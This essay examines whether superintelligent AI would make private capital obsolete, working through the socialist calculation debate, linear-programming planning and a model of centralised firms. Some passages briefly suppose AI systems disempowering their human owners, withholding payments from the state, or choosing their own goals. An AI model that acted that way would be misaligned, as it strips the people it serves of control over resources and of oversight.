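# Would superintelligence make private capital obsolete, and would control of resources pass to the state or to a wealthy few?

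## What would it mean for private capital to become obsolete?

Private capital is productive property owned by individuals and companies, such as factories, office buildings, farmland, computer chips and software, along with the shares and deeds that entitle their holders to the income from it. In most countries, its owners decide much of what the economy produces and collect a large part of the income. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened an old argument about whether this is the best arrangement and started a newer one about whether it could last even if people wanted to keep it.

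Some writers expect an AI far more capable than people to allocate resources so well that private ownership would serve no purpose. Others expect owners of capital to end up with nearly everything, because their machines would do the work they now pay people to do. The two groups are often arguing about different claims, partly because "obsolete" can mean several things.

### The basic terms

Economists use "capital" for everything productive other than labour, and usually for the legal claims on it as well. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after automation by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, gives the example of a barber shop, where the chair and scissors are capital and the barber's work is labour. A banknote is not capital in the productive sense, though it can buy some.

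The capital share is the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers. In the developed world it has historically ranged from 20 to 40 per cent. Trammell and Patel expect it to approach 100 per cent once machines can run without people.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) defines "transformative AI" in nearly the same way. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including economic decision-making.

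An economy is fully automated when machines are abundant and can produce every good and service, or a close substitute, without human labour. AGI alone would not bring this about, since a program that can design a water treatment plant still needs workers or machines to build it. Trammell and Patel allow that people might keep their jobs in a fully automated economy, even at very high wages, even though their labour would not be needed. The economy would still count as fully automated if human athletes and musicians went on performing, provided that audiences regarded some machine-made entertainment as a reasonable alternative.

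### Four claims under one word

Somebody who says that AI will make private capital obsolete may be making any of these claims:

1. Prices will no longer be the best way to allocate resources.
2. Private ownership will no longer serve a purpose.
3. Money saved today will buy nothing of importance later.
4. Owners will no longer be able to enforce their claims.

The claim about prices is the oldest, and Martin Sandbu, an economics commentator at the *Financial Times*, revived it in 2026. An extract from his column appears in *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), published by INDEP, a network that promotes democratic economic planning. Sandbu suggests that AI could become "the handmaid of the socialist planned economy", something he thinks was never realistic before. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), by the pension investor APG,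 explains that AI may weaken the traditional objection to central planning, which was that no planner could gather enough information. Economists call this the knowledge problem and associate it with Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the relevant facts are local and often unspoken. If Sandbu is right, we would have a better way to decide where steel and electricity should go, but we would still have to decide who should own the steelworks.

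Whether private ownership would still serve a purpose depends on the reasons for having it. One standard defence is that people work harder and take more risks when they can keep the proceeds. Trammell and Patel think this defence would no longer apply under full automation, because machines would supply both the labour and the entrepreneurship. The main reason they see for retaining private property after that is to keep the means of production, and the "real power" that goes with them, spread among many people. Without that reason, they write, "we might as well go fully communist", with the state holding all the capital, gaining from the larger scale, and sharing out the product equally.

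*In defense of ASI socialism*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same case more bluntly (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Its author would prefer that AI development stop short of superintelligence. Failing that, the author wants everyone to cede long-term control of capital to the state just before superintelligence arrives, and the state to then pass control to an AI instructed to distribute equally. The author argues that such a system would give everyone a very good standard of living even at 1 per cent of the efficiency of a capitalist economy with the same technology. Someone could therefore think that private ownership has lost its purpose and still think that markets allocate resources better than the AI would.

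The problem with the plan is political, and the author admits to having no strong views on the politics. If the remaining reason for private property is to keep power dispersed, giving all property to a single AI would defeat that purpose. One commenter on the post compared the result to enlightened despotism.

Gizmodo's *World’s Richest Man Says Don’t Bother Saving for Retirement* quotes Elon Musk telling podcast listeners not to put money away for 10 or 20 years from now, because "It won't matter." Musk's reason, on Gizmodo's account, is that AI will push down the cost of everything. According to NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?*, OpenAI has warned its investors that it may be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Musk describes a world in which nobody needs savings, while OpenAI's warning would also cover one in which people still need savings but theirs have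 become worthless.

Musk's version also depends on what people want to buy. Food and medicine might become nearly free, but Trammell and Patel expect the very rich to bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. Gizmodo mentions that Musk had just gone to court over a $139 billion pay package. This fits his view better than it seems to if money can still buy control of companies long after people stop needing it for groceries.

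The remaining issue is enforcement. In *Capitalism may be reinventing socialism*, a commentary in *Fortune*, Gomes (2026) argues that capitalism depends on property rights being cheap to enforce, an assumption economists seldom spell out. A bank balance belongs to someone only because the bank can tell who that person is, and a house has an owner because a registry records the title and courts uphold it. AI makes it cheap to imitate a face or voice and to forge a document, so proving a genuine claim could become expensive. Quantum computers, which could break some current encryption, would add to that cost. Gomes cites a 2025 trial in which several central banks and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements protected a payment system against quantum computers. The protection worked, but verifying signatures took about seven times as long.

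Gomes predicts that private owners will need larger and more powerful institutions to guard what they own, but does not predict the end of property. A sevenfold rise in the cost of one computing step would fall far short of that. In a harsher version of the claim, the officials or AI systems guarding the property stop honouring the owners' titles. The factories could then be more productive than ever, and would be obsolete only as *private* capital.

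### Ownership and allocation come apart

Who owns resources and how those resources reach the people who use them are separate questions. People often pair private property with markets and state ownership with planning, but other combinations are possible.

| | Allocation by trade | Allocation by one plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Private ownership** | Independent cafés that buy coffee and rent premises at market prices | A café chain whose headquarters owns the shops and directs their managers |
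| **State ownership** | Singapore's land: mostly the property of the state, with private firms leading development | The Soviet economy, in which ministries owned the factories and planners set their targets |

In 1962, Victor Glushkov proposed to the Soviet authorities a nationwide computer network that would allocate resources without private property or market prices, according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*.

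The café chain matters more for the argument about AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use such a chain to illustrate a formal model of when decisions should move to the centre. A local manager knows things that headquarters does not, such as the neighbourhood's tastes, and while nobody can transfer that knowledge, it makes sense to let the manager own and run the shop. Once AI can record and transfer it, headquarters may do better to own the shops and coordinate them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. All of this planning would happen inside private companies. Better planning is therefore a reason to move from the left of the table to the right, but not by itself a reason to move from the top row to the bottom.

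In the Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model, however, control follows ownership, so headquarters gains more authority over the shops in a café chain by owning them. Applied to a whole economy, that logic leads to a single organisation owning everything. The organisation might be a government or one enormous company, and the quality of its plans doesn't determine which. The argument from good planning to *state* ownership needs a further premise about politics, for instance that no government would tolerate a private company of that size.

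The remaining combination, state ownership with trade, already exists in part in Singapore. The country has an exceptionally successful market economy, yet the state owns an estimated 75 to 80 per cent of the land, according to a World Bank study cited by Gomes. Gomes warns, however, that Singapore is a small city-state with unusually effective institutions, so it may be a poor guide to the United States.

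In a footnote, Trammell and Patel take the same combination to its limit, pointing out that a state could own *all* the capital without planning anything centrally. AI entrepreneurs would compete with one another, try out new products and sell to other AI-run businesses, each tracking only the prices and local details relevant to its own venture. Trammell and Patel hope that private individuals would receive cash from time to time. These individuals would choose what to consume and take part in politics, but they would have no say over production. Such an economy would be communist only in the sense that the state owned the capital.

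No such economy exists, and it might not work as described. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that real prices for capital goods cannot form without private owners, and it is unclear whether ventures that share one owner would generate prices worth following. Still, the footnote shows that a person could accept that markets will always beat planning and still expect private capital to disappear.

The table leaves out enforcement, which can change the outcome in any of its four cells. If the AI entrepreneurs in Trammell and Patel's economy stopped sending the cash, and nobody could make them resume, the state would hold only a legal title.

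### Why scarcity survives abundance

Even a very rich society would face these questions, because energy, land and matter are finite and have rival uses. A stretch of desert covered with solar panels for a data centre cannot also be a nature reserve. This is what economists mean by scarcity, and it applies to a superintelligence too. The Cosmos Institute essay is subtitled "Even superintelligence needs a price", which is right if "price" means some measure of what one gives up by using a thing one way rather than another. The two sides dispute whether that measure has to come from trade between owners.

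Trammell and Patel presume that the share of the world's income going to owners of natural resources, now about 5 per cent, would rise to 100 per cent if technology reached its limits and solar panels and robot factories filled the world. Their essay does not spell out the mechanism, but the likely explanation is that machines can build more machines but not more land or sunlight. Extra machines would become cheap, while land and sunlight would stay scarce and their owners could charge for them. Trammell and Patel add that the share may stay low for a long time, so chips or factories might still be the scarce resource for decades.

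Some consumer goods stay scarce as well. *In defense of ASI socialism* asks who would get to live in New York City, and answers that the AI will think of something relatively fair. Maybe it will, but that would still be a way of allocating a scarce good, and some people would miss out. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives authentic old artefacts as another example, and treats unequal shares of such prestige goods as a fairly harmless kind of inequality. It also points out that the galaxy has around 400 billion stars and there are roughly 3,000 billionaires, so there might be plenty of room for everyone's ambitions.

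That is reassuring only for people whose wants have a limit. Someone who wants to fill as many star systems as possible with one kind of civilisation will always have a use for another star system, and will come into conflict with anyone who wants to fill them with a different kind.

### Four possible outcomes

Most forecasts for private capital come down to one of four outcomes, although a real economy could pass through more than one of them.

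Trammell and Patel expect wealth to become concentrated in private hands unless there is strong redistribution. Almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were wealthiest when machines replaced labour, or to their heirs, and within that group to those who saved the most and invested for the longest term.

Under state control, a government would either own capital itself or leave it in private ownership and direct how it is used. In the second case, company registers would still list private owners, as they do under capitalism, which is one reason to consider ownership and control separately.

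Human owners might also lose control to the AI systems that manage their property. Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares the coming change to the industrial revolution, when factory owners overtook landowners who had started with far more. Existing assets would give their owners little protection if new kinds of assets became the ones that mattered and AI systems acquired them first.

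Forced redistribution would take wealth from the largest owners, by taxation or revolt, and spread it among everyone else. Capital could stay private but have many more owners. The Astral Codex Ten essay rates heavy taxation by elected governments as "pretty likely". It argues that voters tolerate great fortunes while capitalism is needed for growth, and might feel less generous towards "immortal unemployed plutocrats".

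## Why did economists conclude that no planner could replace markets?

In *Calculation in-Natura, from Neurath to Kantorovich*, Cockshott (2008) writes that in the 1950s even enemies of socialism mostly accepted that a planned economy could work, but by the 1990s orthodox economists took for granted that it could not. The Soviet bloc had collapsed in between, but the arguments against planning date from the socialist calculation debate, which began in Vienna just after the First World War.

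### Planning without money

In Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the economist Lynne Kiesling recounts how Otto Neurath, also an economist, argued that the war had shown a government could plan a complex economy from the centre, and that money would become unnecessary. Planners would instead calculate in physical quantities, such as tonnes of coal and hours of work. The proposal assumes that what works in war will work in peace, when people want a much wider range of goods. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), socialists themselves, defend central planning at length in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, but they agree that Neurath's version was highly problematic in peacetime and note that the leading Marxist Karl Kautsky thought so too.

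Mises (1920) made the best-known objection in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. He conceded that a socialist state could find out what people wanted. Citizens would receive coupons for consumer goods and could swap them, so if people regularly gave five cigarettes for one cigar, the authorities would know how much people valued one relative to the other. People could even use money for these swaps. But the state would own every coal mine and blast furnace, so nobody would buy or sell them and they would have no prices.

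He illustrated the difficulty with a railway. A new line would make it cheaper to move some goods, but building it would use up iron, coal, machines and labour. To find out whether the saving exceeds the cost, someone has to express both in one unit, which in a market economy is money. A socialist state could still decide to build the line, but it would be relying on "vague estimates".

The argument is that planners choosing among many ways of producing something need to compare costs in a common unit. For capital goods, only prices provide that unit, and capital goods have prices only if independent owners trade them. The argument depends mostly on this claim about ownership. Mises imagined a compromise in which a state coal syndicate charged a state iron syndicate for coal. He insisted that the charge would not be a real price unless each syndicate owned its own means of production, in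 which case, he said, the system would no longer be socialist.

He also thought that counting in hours of labour would not help. Suppose goods P and Q each take ten hours in all. P needs eight hours of direct work and two units of a raw material, while Q needs nine hours and one unit, and each unit of the material takes an hour to produce. P and Q would therefore have the same value if measured in labour, even though P uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce.

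Mises also conceded two points that proved important. Planners could in theory carry on from the last set of market decisions if nothing in the economy ever changed. They might also be able to value a resource by working out which needs would go unmet without it, though he denied that they could express that value in a common unit, as money prices do.

### Lange and Lerner's planning board

Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had already shown that one could write the conditions for equilibrium in a socialist economy as a set of simultaneous equations, which a planner would need to solve to find prices. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations at once.

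The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that nobody had to. *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (Lange 1936) describes a scheme in which the state owns the major industries and a central board announces a price for every means of production. State managers take these prices as given, choose the cheapest way of producing, and set output at the level where one more unit would cost what it sells for. If steel runs short, the board raises its price, and if steel piles up, the board lowers it. Abba Lerner proposed a similar scheme at about the same time.

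Lange disputed the claim about ownership. He argued that a price can mean the rate at which owners exchange two goods or, more generally, the "terms on which alternatives are offered". In his view, planners need only the terms, which a board can announce without anyone trading capital goods such as blast furnaces. He suggested putting up a statue of Mises in the hall of the Central Planning Board to thank him for raising the problem.

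The scheme assumes that managers will follow the rules even when nobody can easily check their costs, and that prices will eventually settle. In 1967, Lange acknowledged that he had simply assumed prices would settle. Cottrell and Cockshott raise a more practical difficulty. Until prices settle, they are wrong, and factories may have asked for more steel than there is. In a market, the steel goes to whoever pays most, but Lange's board has no such rule, and a factory that goes without steel will fail to supply its own customers.

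Mises replied that salaried managers could never replace capitalists, who move money out of failing businesses and into promising ones because their own fortunes are at stake. Cottrell and Cockshott "flatly disagree". They think prestige for good decisions and demotion for bad ones would be enough, and point out that Mises and Hayek did their best work in defence of capitalism without needing the prospect of great wealth. That is a fair point about authors, but an economist's mistaken argument does not use up physical capital the way a bad investment does.

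### Hayek's scattered facts

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, granted that if a single mind had all the relevant facts, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic, but he denied that any mind could have them. These facts include which machine is standing idle, who has a skill that an employer could put to better use, and which cargo ship is about to sail half-empty. People on the spot know these facts, which keep changing. A central office cannot collect them as statistics, because statistics lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine what someone should do.

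Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the people on the spot. They still need to know something about the rest of the economy, and he thought they could learn enough from prices. Suppose a source of tin dries up, or somebody finds a new use for tin. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A manufacturer of cans does not need to know why in order to use less tin. Some manufacturers will switch to substitutes, which become scarcer in turn, and the effects spread through the economy even though hardly anyone involved knows what caused them.

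Mises had argued that planners would have no common unit for comparing costs, while Hayek argued that they would have no way of gathering the facts to compare. Hayek agreed that a single mind in charge of everything would have to give each scarce resource a number reflecting its importance to the whole. He explicitly criticized Joseph Schumpeter for writing that consumers who value final goods also value the machines that make them. Hayek answered that this follows only for someone who also knows the conditions of supply everywhere, and nobody does. He also objected that prices set centrally by Lange's board would adjust too slowly in a world of constant change.

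Economists did not immediately accept Hayek's argument. Cottrell and Cockshott report that Abram Bergson, Paul Samuelson and other prominent economists of the early post-war years thought Lange had won the debate. In these economists' account, Mises had called planning impossible, Hayek had retreated to calling it impractical, and Lange had shown that it was feasible at least in principle. In the 1980s, Don Lavoie and others disputed this account. They argued that Lange had solved the problem only for an unchanging economy, which Mises had never thought difficult, and had not addressed how planners would keep up with new techniques and tastes. If Lavoie is right, faster computers would not help, because nobody can write down the equations they would need to solve.

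### How a plan yields its own prices

Meanwhile, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had come to the problem through industry. The laboratory of the Plywood Trust brought a production problem to Leningrad State University, where he realised that many questions about machines, fuel and freight had the same mathematical form.

*Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich, 1939) begins with a workshop that has seven machines of three types and makes a two-part item. The workshop produces 77 complete sets a day if each type of machine makes equal numbers of both parts. The total rises to 86, at no extra expense, if each type concentrates on the part it is *relatively* good at making.

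Mathematicians now call this kind of problem linear programming. The task is to maximize a weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within limits. "Linear" means that the hundredth item takes as much steel as the first.

Suppose that a factory makes x pumps and y stoves. Each pump takes one unit of steel and two machine hours, and each stove takes one unit of steel and one machine hour. The factory has 100 units of steel and 150 machine hours. The planners value a pump at 3 and a stove at 2, so they want to maximise 3x + 2y subject to:

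- x + y ≤ 100 (steel)
- 2x + y ≤ 150 (machine hours)

| Plan | Steel used | Machine hours used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 pumps, no stoves | 75 | 150 | 225 |
| No pumps, 100 stoves | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| **50 pumps, 50 stoves** | 100 | 150 | **250** |
| 49 pumps, 52 stoves (one extra unit of steel) | 101 | 150 | 251 |
| 51 pumps, 49 stoves (one extra machine hour) | 100 | 151 | 251 |

No plan can be worth more than 250, because the two limits add up to 3x + 2y ≤ 250, and 3x + 2y is the value of the plan. Making 50 of each reaches 250.

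The shadow price of a scarce resource is the gain from having one more unit of it. One more unit of steel raises the best attainable value from 250 to 251, so steel has a shadow price of 1. An extra machine hour is also worth 1. These prices hold only within a range. Beyond 150 units of steel, the factory would not have enough machine hours to use more, so extra steel would be worth nothing.

Within that range, shadow prices let a local manager assess a proposal without seeing the rest of the plan. Suppose a kettle takes two units of steel and one machine hour. At the shadow prices of steel and machine time, it costs 3, so a small batch is worth making only if the planners value a kettle at more than 3.

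Kantorovich's method finds the best plan and these prices together. He first used the prices to help find the solution and called them "resolving multipliers", according to his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics* (1975). Their economic meaning became clear shortly afterwards. He wrote his main book on the subject in 1942, but it was not published until 1959, according to Katsenelinboigen's *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union*.

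The result undermines part of Mises's argument by showing that a common unit of cost need not come from trade between owners. Nobody in the example trades steel, yet the planners can price steel and machine hours in the same unit by asking what they would lose if they had less of each, a method Mises himself had mentioned. The method also works in a changing economy, since the planners can repeat the calculation whenever the figures change.

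But somebody had to supply the figures. The 3 and the 2 might come from consumer markets, which Mises thought could exist under socialism. The quantities of steel and machine hours, and how much of each a product requires, are the sort of facts that Hayek said no centre could gather for a whole economy.

### Could a computer plan a whole economy?

By 1967 Lange thought computers had settled the matter. He wrote that his answer to Hayek and Robbins would now be "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He saw the market as only a computing device from before the electronic age.

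He conceded that some economic processes were too complex for any computer. He also expected shops to go on selling consumer goods, so planners would have to check their forecasts against actual sales. But he believed that planners with computers could work out the future shadow prices needed for long-term investment, which markets had never done. Investors need future prices because a large investment changes the conditions that today's prices reflect.

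The estimate of "less than a second" was optimistic. In 1975 Kantorovich said modern computers could handle problems with thousands of constraints and up to hundreds of thousands of variables, but the Soviet economy had about 10 million distinct products.

Cottrell and Cockshott took that figure as their starting point. Making steel requires coal, and mining coal requires steel, so planners who want a given list of final goods have to work out the total output of every product together. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for n products. On a mid-1980s supercomputer executing 200 million instructions a second, it would have taken about 1.5 million years. A method that starts from a guess and improves it over 20 rounds would have taken about three years. Cottrell and Cockshott then assumed that a typical product has only about 100 direct inputs. Almost every entry in the table of inputs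 is therefore zero, and skipping the zeros cuts the second method's running time to 17 minutes.

That is an impressive reduction, but the 17-minute calculation produces a plan that balances, along with the amount of labour that goes into each good, and not necessarily the best plan. It establishes how much coal a given list of goods requires with given methods, but not which goods and methods to choose. Cottrell and Cockshott propose a separate procedure through which consumers' choices would guide the list.

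In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012) considers how long a computer would take to find the best plan for an economy. He reports that the computing time for the best linear programming methods grows roughly with the problem's size to the power of 3.5, so a problem 1,000 times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. In 2012 a desktop computer could handle 12 million variables in a few minutes, and one estimate put the number of Soviet products in 1983 at 12 million. But a plan must also account for where each product is, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow. Distinguishing 1,000 locations brings the total to 12 billion variables. Even if the smaller problem took one second, the larger one would take about 1,000 years.

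Some Soviet reformers hoped to avoid this problem by having central planners calculate prices and leaving other decisions to firms. As far as anyone knew in 2012, calculating the prices was as hard as calculating the plan.

The estimates of 17 minutes and 1,000 years can both be right, because they are for different problems. Shalizi's estimate of 1,000 years is also an upper limit that covers the hardest cases, and a real economy might have some structure that makes the problem easier. He rejects the idea that planners could split the economy into parts that do not affect one another because, if nothing else, every part needs labour. But he estimates that about 35 doublings of computing speed would close the gap, which would take half a century if computers kept improving at their usual rate. The obstacle might therefore be gone by the 2060s, so it does not show that planning is impossible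 in principle.

Shalizi's point about non-linear production is harder to overcome with more computing power. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew, an aircraft and a runway however few passengers are on board, and an airline can't run half a flight. With costs like these, a mixture of two workable plans may not be workable. Mathematicians call such problems non-convex, and no general-purpose method solves them efficiently. The standard proofs that markets allocate resources efficiently also fail under these conditions, and Shalizi thinks fixed costs tend to produce monopolies.

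### If computing power were unlimited

Even if a computer could solve any of these problems instantly, the planners would still need data. Cottrell and Cockshott set the question of data aside in their paper, but elsewhere they proposed a national network of cheap computers, with a spreadsheet for every enterprise. Kantorovich warned that the necessary data often contained considerable errors and sometimes did not exist, because nobody had needed them before. He added that planning would succeed only if people had a personal interest in reporting correctly.

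Managers may have a reason to misreport their capacity. Suppose the manager in the earlier example wants an easier target and reports 140 machine hours instead of 150. The computer will calculate correctly from that false figure and recommend 40 pumps and 60 stoves, with a value of 240, which is 10 less than the economy could have produced. Shalizi knows of no good mathematical remedy for this.

Even honest reports might not give a planner enough information. Karadimas (2023), in *The Epistemic Impossibility of Economic Calculation*, observes that Hayek's argument leaves open the possibility that a machine could gather all the local facts, and tries to rule that out. He argues that data can only represent a local situation, whereas the people in it observe it directly. This argument seems too strong, because managers in ordinary companies also rely on reports, and planners would only need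 data good enough to beat the market.

A better reason for doubt is that some of the facts a planner needs may not exist until people trade. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela defend this Hayekian view in a 2023 paper, which the blog Conversable Economist summarises. They wrote it partly in response to Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who expects big data and AI to make a planned economy achievable. In their view, consumers do not know what they will choose until they face actual goods at actual prices, and firms do not know how they will respond to a shock until it hits them. A planner could run experiments to find out, but would have to give people real choices with real costs, which would look a lot like a market.

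Somebody also has to decide what the plan should achieve. If the planners in the example valued a stove at 4 instead of 2, the best plan for the same factory and workers would be 100 stoves and no pumps. Fifty machine hours would go unused, the shadow price of a machine hour would fall to zero, and that of steel would rise to 4. A company can avoid most of this difficulty by maximising profit, but Shalizi argues that this makes no sense for a whole economy, because profits are claims on what other people produce.

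Citizens also could not vote on the relative value of 12 million products. They could vote on a summary, but officials would have to fill in the details using their own value judgements. Shalizi is just as critical of the objective built into markets, which give more weight to the wishes of people with more money. He suggests that markets would work better if people had roughly equal amounts to spend. This is an argument for redistributing income, but it doesn't help a central planner define an objective.

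New products are a different problem. Linear programming can determine how many pumps and stoves to make, but it can't invent a new product, because it chooses only among activities that somebody has already listed. Cottrell and Cockshott accept that an economy has to experiment, but deny that only capitalists can do it. They would set aside a share of society's labour as an "innovation budget" and divide it between two or more agencies, so that an inventor turned down by one could apply to another. Successful products would enter the regular plan. This would be better than having to persuade a single ministry, but an inventor in a market economy can approach dozens of investors, and if they all refuse, she can still use her own savings.

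## Does advanced AI remove the obstacles to planning?

Hayek's followers think planners can't get many of the facts they need, a problem that faster computers alone would not solve. Advanced AI might help more, because it can gather and interpret information as well as calculate. *Max*, a thought experiment about an AI that runs an economy, attributes the failures of twentieth-century planning mainly to people's inability to manage the data and the computation. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, quote the legal scholar Feng Xiang, who thinks AI now presents "a real alternative to the market signals".

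Brynjolfsson and Hitzig formalize this idea. Their conclusions are about café chains rather than countries, but the model shows what AI would have to change before a central office should take over.

### Two managers and a headquarters

The chain has two shops, and either headquarters owns both or each manager owns the one she runs. Headquarters and the two managers agree on an arrangement, then decide how much effort to put into the business. A manager might study her neighbourhood's tastes, for example. No contract can specify that kind of effort in advance, so her willingness to make it depends on the share of the proceeds she expects to bargain for later.

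Brynjolfsson and Hitzig calculate these shares using the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds to the group over every order in which the parties could join. Three parties can join in six orders. In two of them, a given manager joins last, so her effort adds to the output of the whole chain. In one, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining three, she joins before headquarters and can use only any assets she owns, because the model rules out deals between managers that bypass headquarters.

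The comparison then depends on two numbers:

- **The coordination gain, λ**, is how many times more productive effort becomes when headquarters directs both shops together. If λ is 1, coordination adds nothing.
- **Local autonomy, α**, is the fraction of her productivity that a manager would keep if she ran her own shop without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

Let v be the value of a little extra effort by a manager who works with headquarters on her shop alone. If headquarters owns both shops, her effort is worth λv in one order out of six, and nothing in the three orders where she is on her own, because she has no shop. If she owns her shop, her effort is worth only v in that one order, but αv in the other three. The two orders in which she joins last are the same either way. Central ownership therefore gives her a stronger incentive when

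λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the shops. So if λ is greater than 1 + 3α, everyone has more reason to invest under central ownership, and the chain does better (Proposition 1). If α is 0.2, λ has to exceed 1.6. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership could still be better at a λ of 1.3 if headquarters' effort mattered much more than the managers' effort.

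All this assumes that headquarters can use a shop without its manager. To represent Hayek's view, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suppose instead that a shop is worthless without local knowledge that only its manager can hold. Headquarters then has the same incentive whether or not it owns the shops, but a manager who doesn't own the shop loses the fallback income that made it worth learning what the neighbours like to eat. The managers should therefore own the shops, no matter how large λ is (Proposition 2).

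AI changes the answer if it lets headquarters copy a manager's knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give examples of software that digitises old records, learns rules of thumb from transcripts and eye-tracking of skilled workers, and finds patterns no human could list, such as signs of fraud. Once the knowledge can move with the shop, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. Even then, a chain with little to gain from coordination should leave its shops to the managers.

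### How much can headquarters handle?

Headquarters also needs the capacity to use what it knows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information a second. They extend the model to N managers and a headquarters that can process at most K̄ shops at a time. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is certain to be better (Proposition 3) when

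λ > (N/K̄) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For ten shops and an α of 0.2, the expression in the outer brackets is 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.24. The threshold then depends on capacity:

| Shops that headquarters can process (K̄) | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.24 |

If a headquarters can keep track of only two of its ten shops, it would have to make effort more than six times as productive to be sure that central ownership is justified. If it can keep track of all ten, a 24 per cent gain in productivity is enough.

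The figure of 6.2 is partly a result of the formula's assumption that a manager gets nothing from working with a headquarters that has no time for her shop. If she got as much as an independent owner would from the same partnership, the threshold for a capacity of two would be about 2.2. Greater capacity would still favour the centre, but by much less.

### From a café chain to an economy

The model concerns control inside an organisation, and the algebra is the same whether the centre is a company or a state. It also assumes that everybody can measure output in a single unit. A real café chain can do this because coffee, rent and wages have market prices, but an organisation that owned everything would have no outside prices to use.

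Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, considers this decisive. Following the economists Murray Rothbard and Oliver Williamson, he argues that planning within a company works only because outside markets supply it with prices, and that AI doesn't change this. Shadow prices are a partial answer. Planners could calculate them if they knew what the economy could produce and what they wanted from it, but the café model takes both as given.

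AI might also move knowledge from the centre outwards. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to the model, the economist Goldfarb points out that much of a franchise's unspoken knowledge is at headquarters, in areas such as marketing and supply chains. Many local decisions are already set out in the franchise manual. A restaurant owner with a good AI could forecast demand and manage stock as a large chain does, and might decide she no longer needed the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards, but expect the centre to keep its advantage wherever the shops depend heavily on one another.

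Goldfarb's argument relies on wide access to AI. He notes that 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024, and that it spread faster than computers or the internet did. That is encouraging, though a restaurant owner who depends on another company's AI may only have replaced dependence on one headquarters with dependence on another. He also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about socialism from a model of firms, and observes that the same reasoning would let him conclude from his own argument that a new age of democratic capitalism is coming.

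### Objections that assume people will stay ahead

Much of the case against AI planning rests on the claim that people can do things machines can't. The Cosmos Institute essay describes a bank manager meeting a business owner about extending a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and his behavior at earlier meetings, but she could not list these cues if asked. The essay argues that a model trained on recordings of such meetings would miss whatever somebody left out when deciding what to record.

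The essay also gives a good reason to be wary of this argument. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, used driving as an example of a skill that no theory of the motor car could replace, and cars now drive themselves. The essay argues that lending is different because it involves interpreting people, while driving is mostly seeing and moving. But an AI could hold the meeting itself, ask questions and learn from which loans went bad. Unlike the bank manager, it could then send everything it had learned to head office.

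Davidson grants that AI can have information, but reserves "knowledge" for what people discover through purposeful action in a particular context. By that definition, nothing a machine achieves could count against the claim that AI lacks knowledge, so it is hard to see what predictions follow from it.

Martinelli offers a more careful version of the argument in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, which classifies agents by what they can do. A speed camera is "active" because it responds to a passing car in a fixed way. A chess program is "reactive" because it can choose among ways of reaching a goal someone has given it. A person who abruptly leaves the office to walk by a lake is "proactive" because she has given herself a new goal. Martinelli argues that entrepreneurs drive the market by setting new goals, and that central planning leaves no room for them. Lange's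 managers, for example, minimise costs within a plan they did not choose.

The argument shows that a planned economy needs some source of new goals, but not that the source must be human. Martinelli responds in a footnote that it is reasonable to assume AGI is impossible in principle, partly because nobody can fully model the human mind. But anyone asking what superintelligence would do to the economy has already rejected that assumption. If a proactive AI set the goals, people would instead have to worry about which goals it chose.

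The Cosmos Institute essay's best example of entrepreneurship is the Walkman. Akio Morita, a co-founder of Sony, launched it in 1979 even though the company's market research had consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Customers didn't know they wanted one until it existed, so data about their stated wishes could not have led to it. This is strong evidence against planning by survey but weaker evidence against planning by a bold AI, because Morita was himself at the top of a large company and overruled the people below him. The market's contribution was to test his decision, since customers were free to refuse to buy the Walkman and Sony would have borne the loss. A planner could run the same test if it let consumers refuse its products and was willing to abandon the failures.

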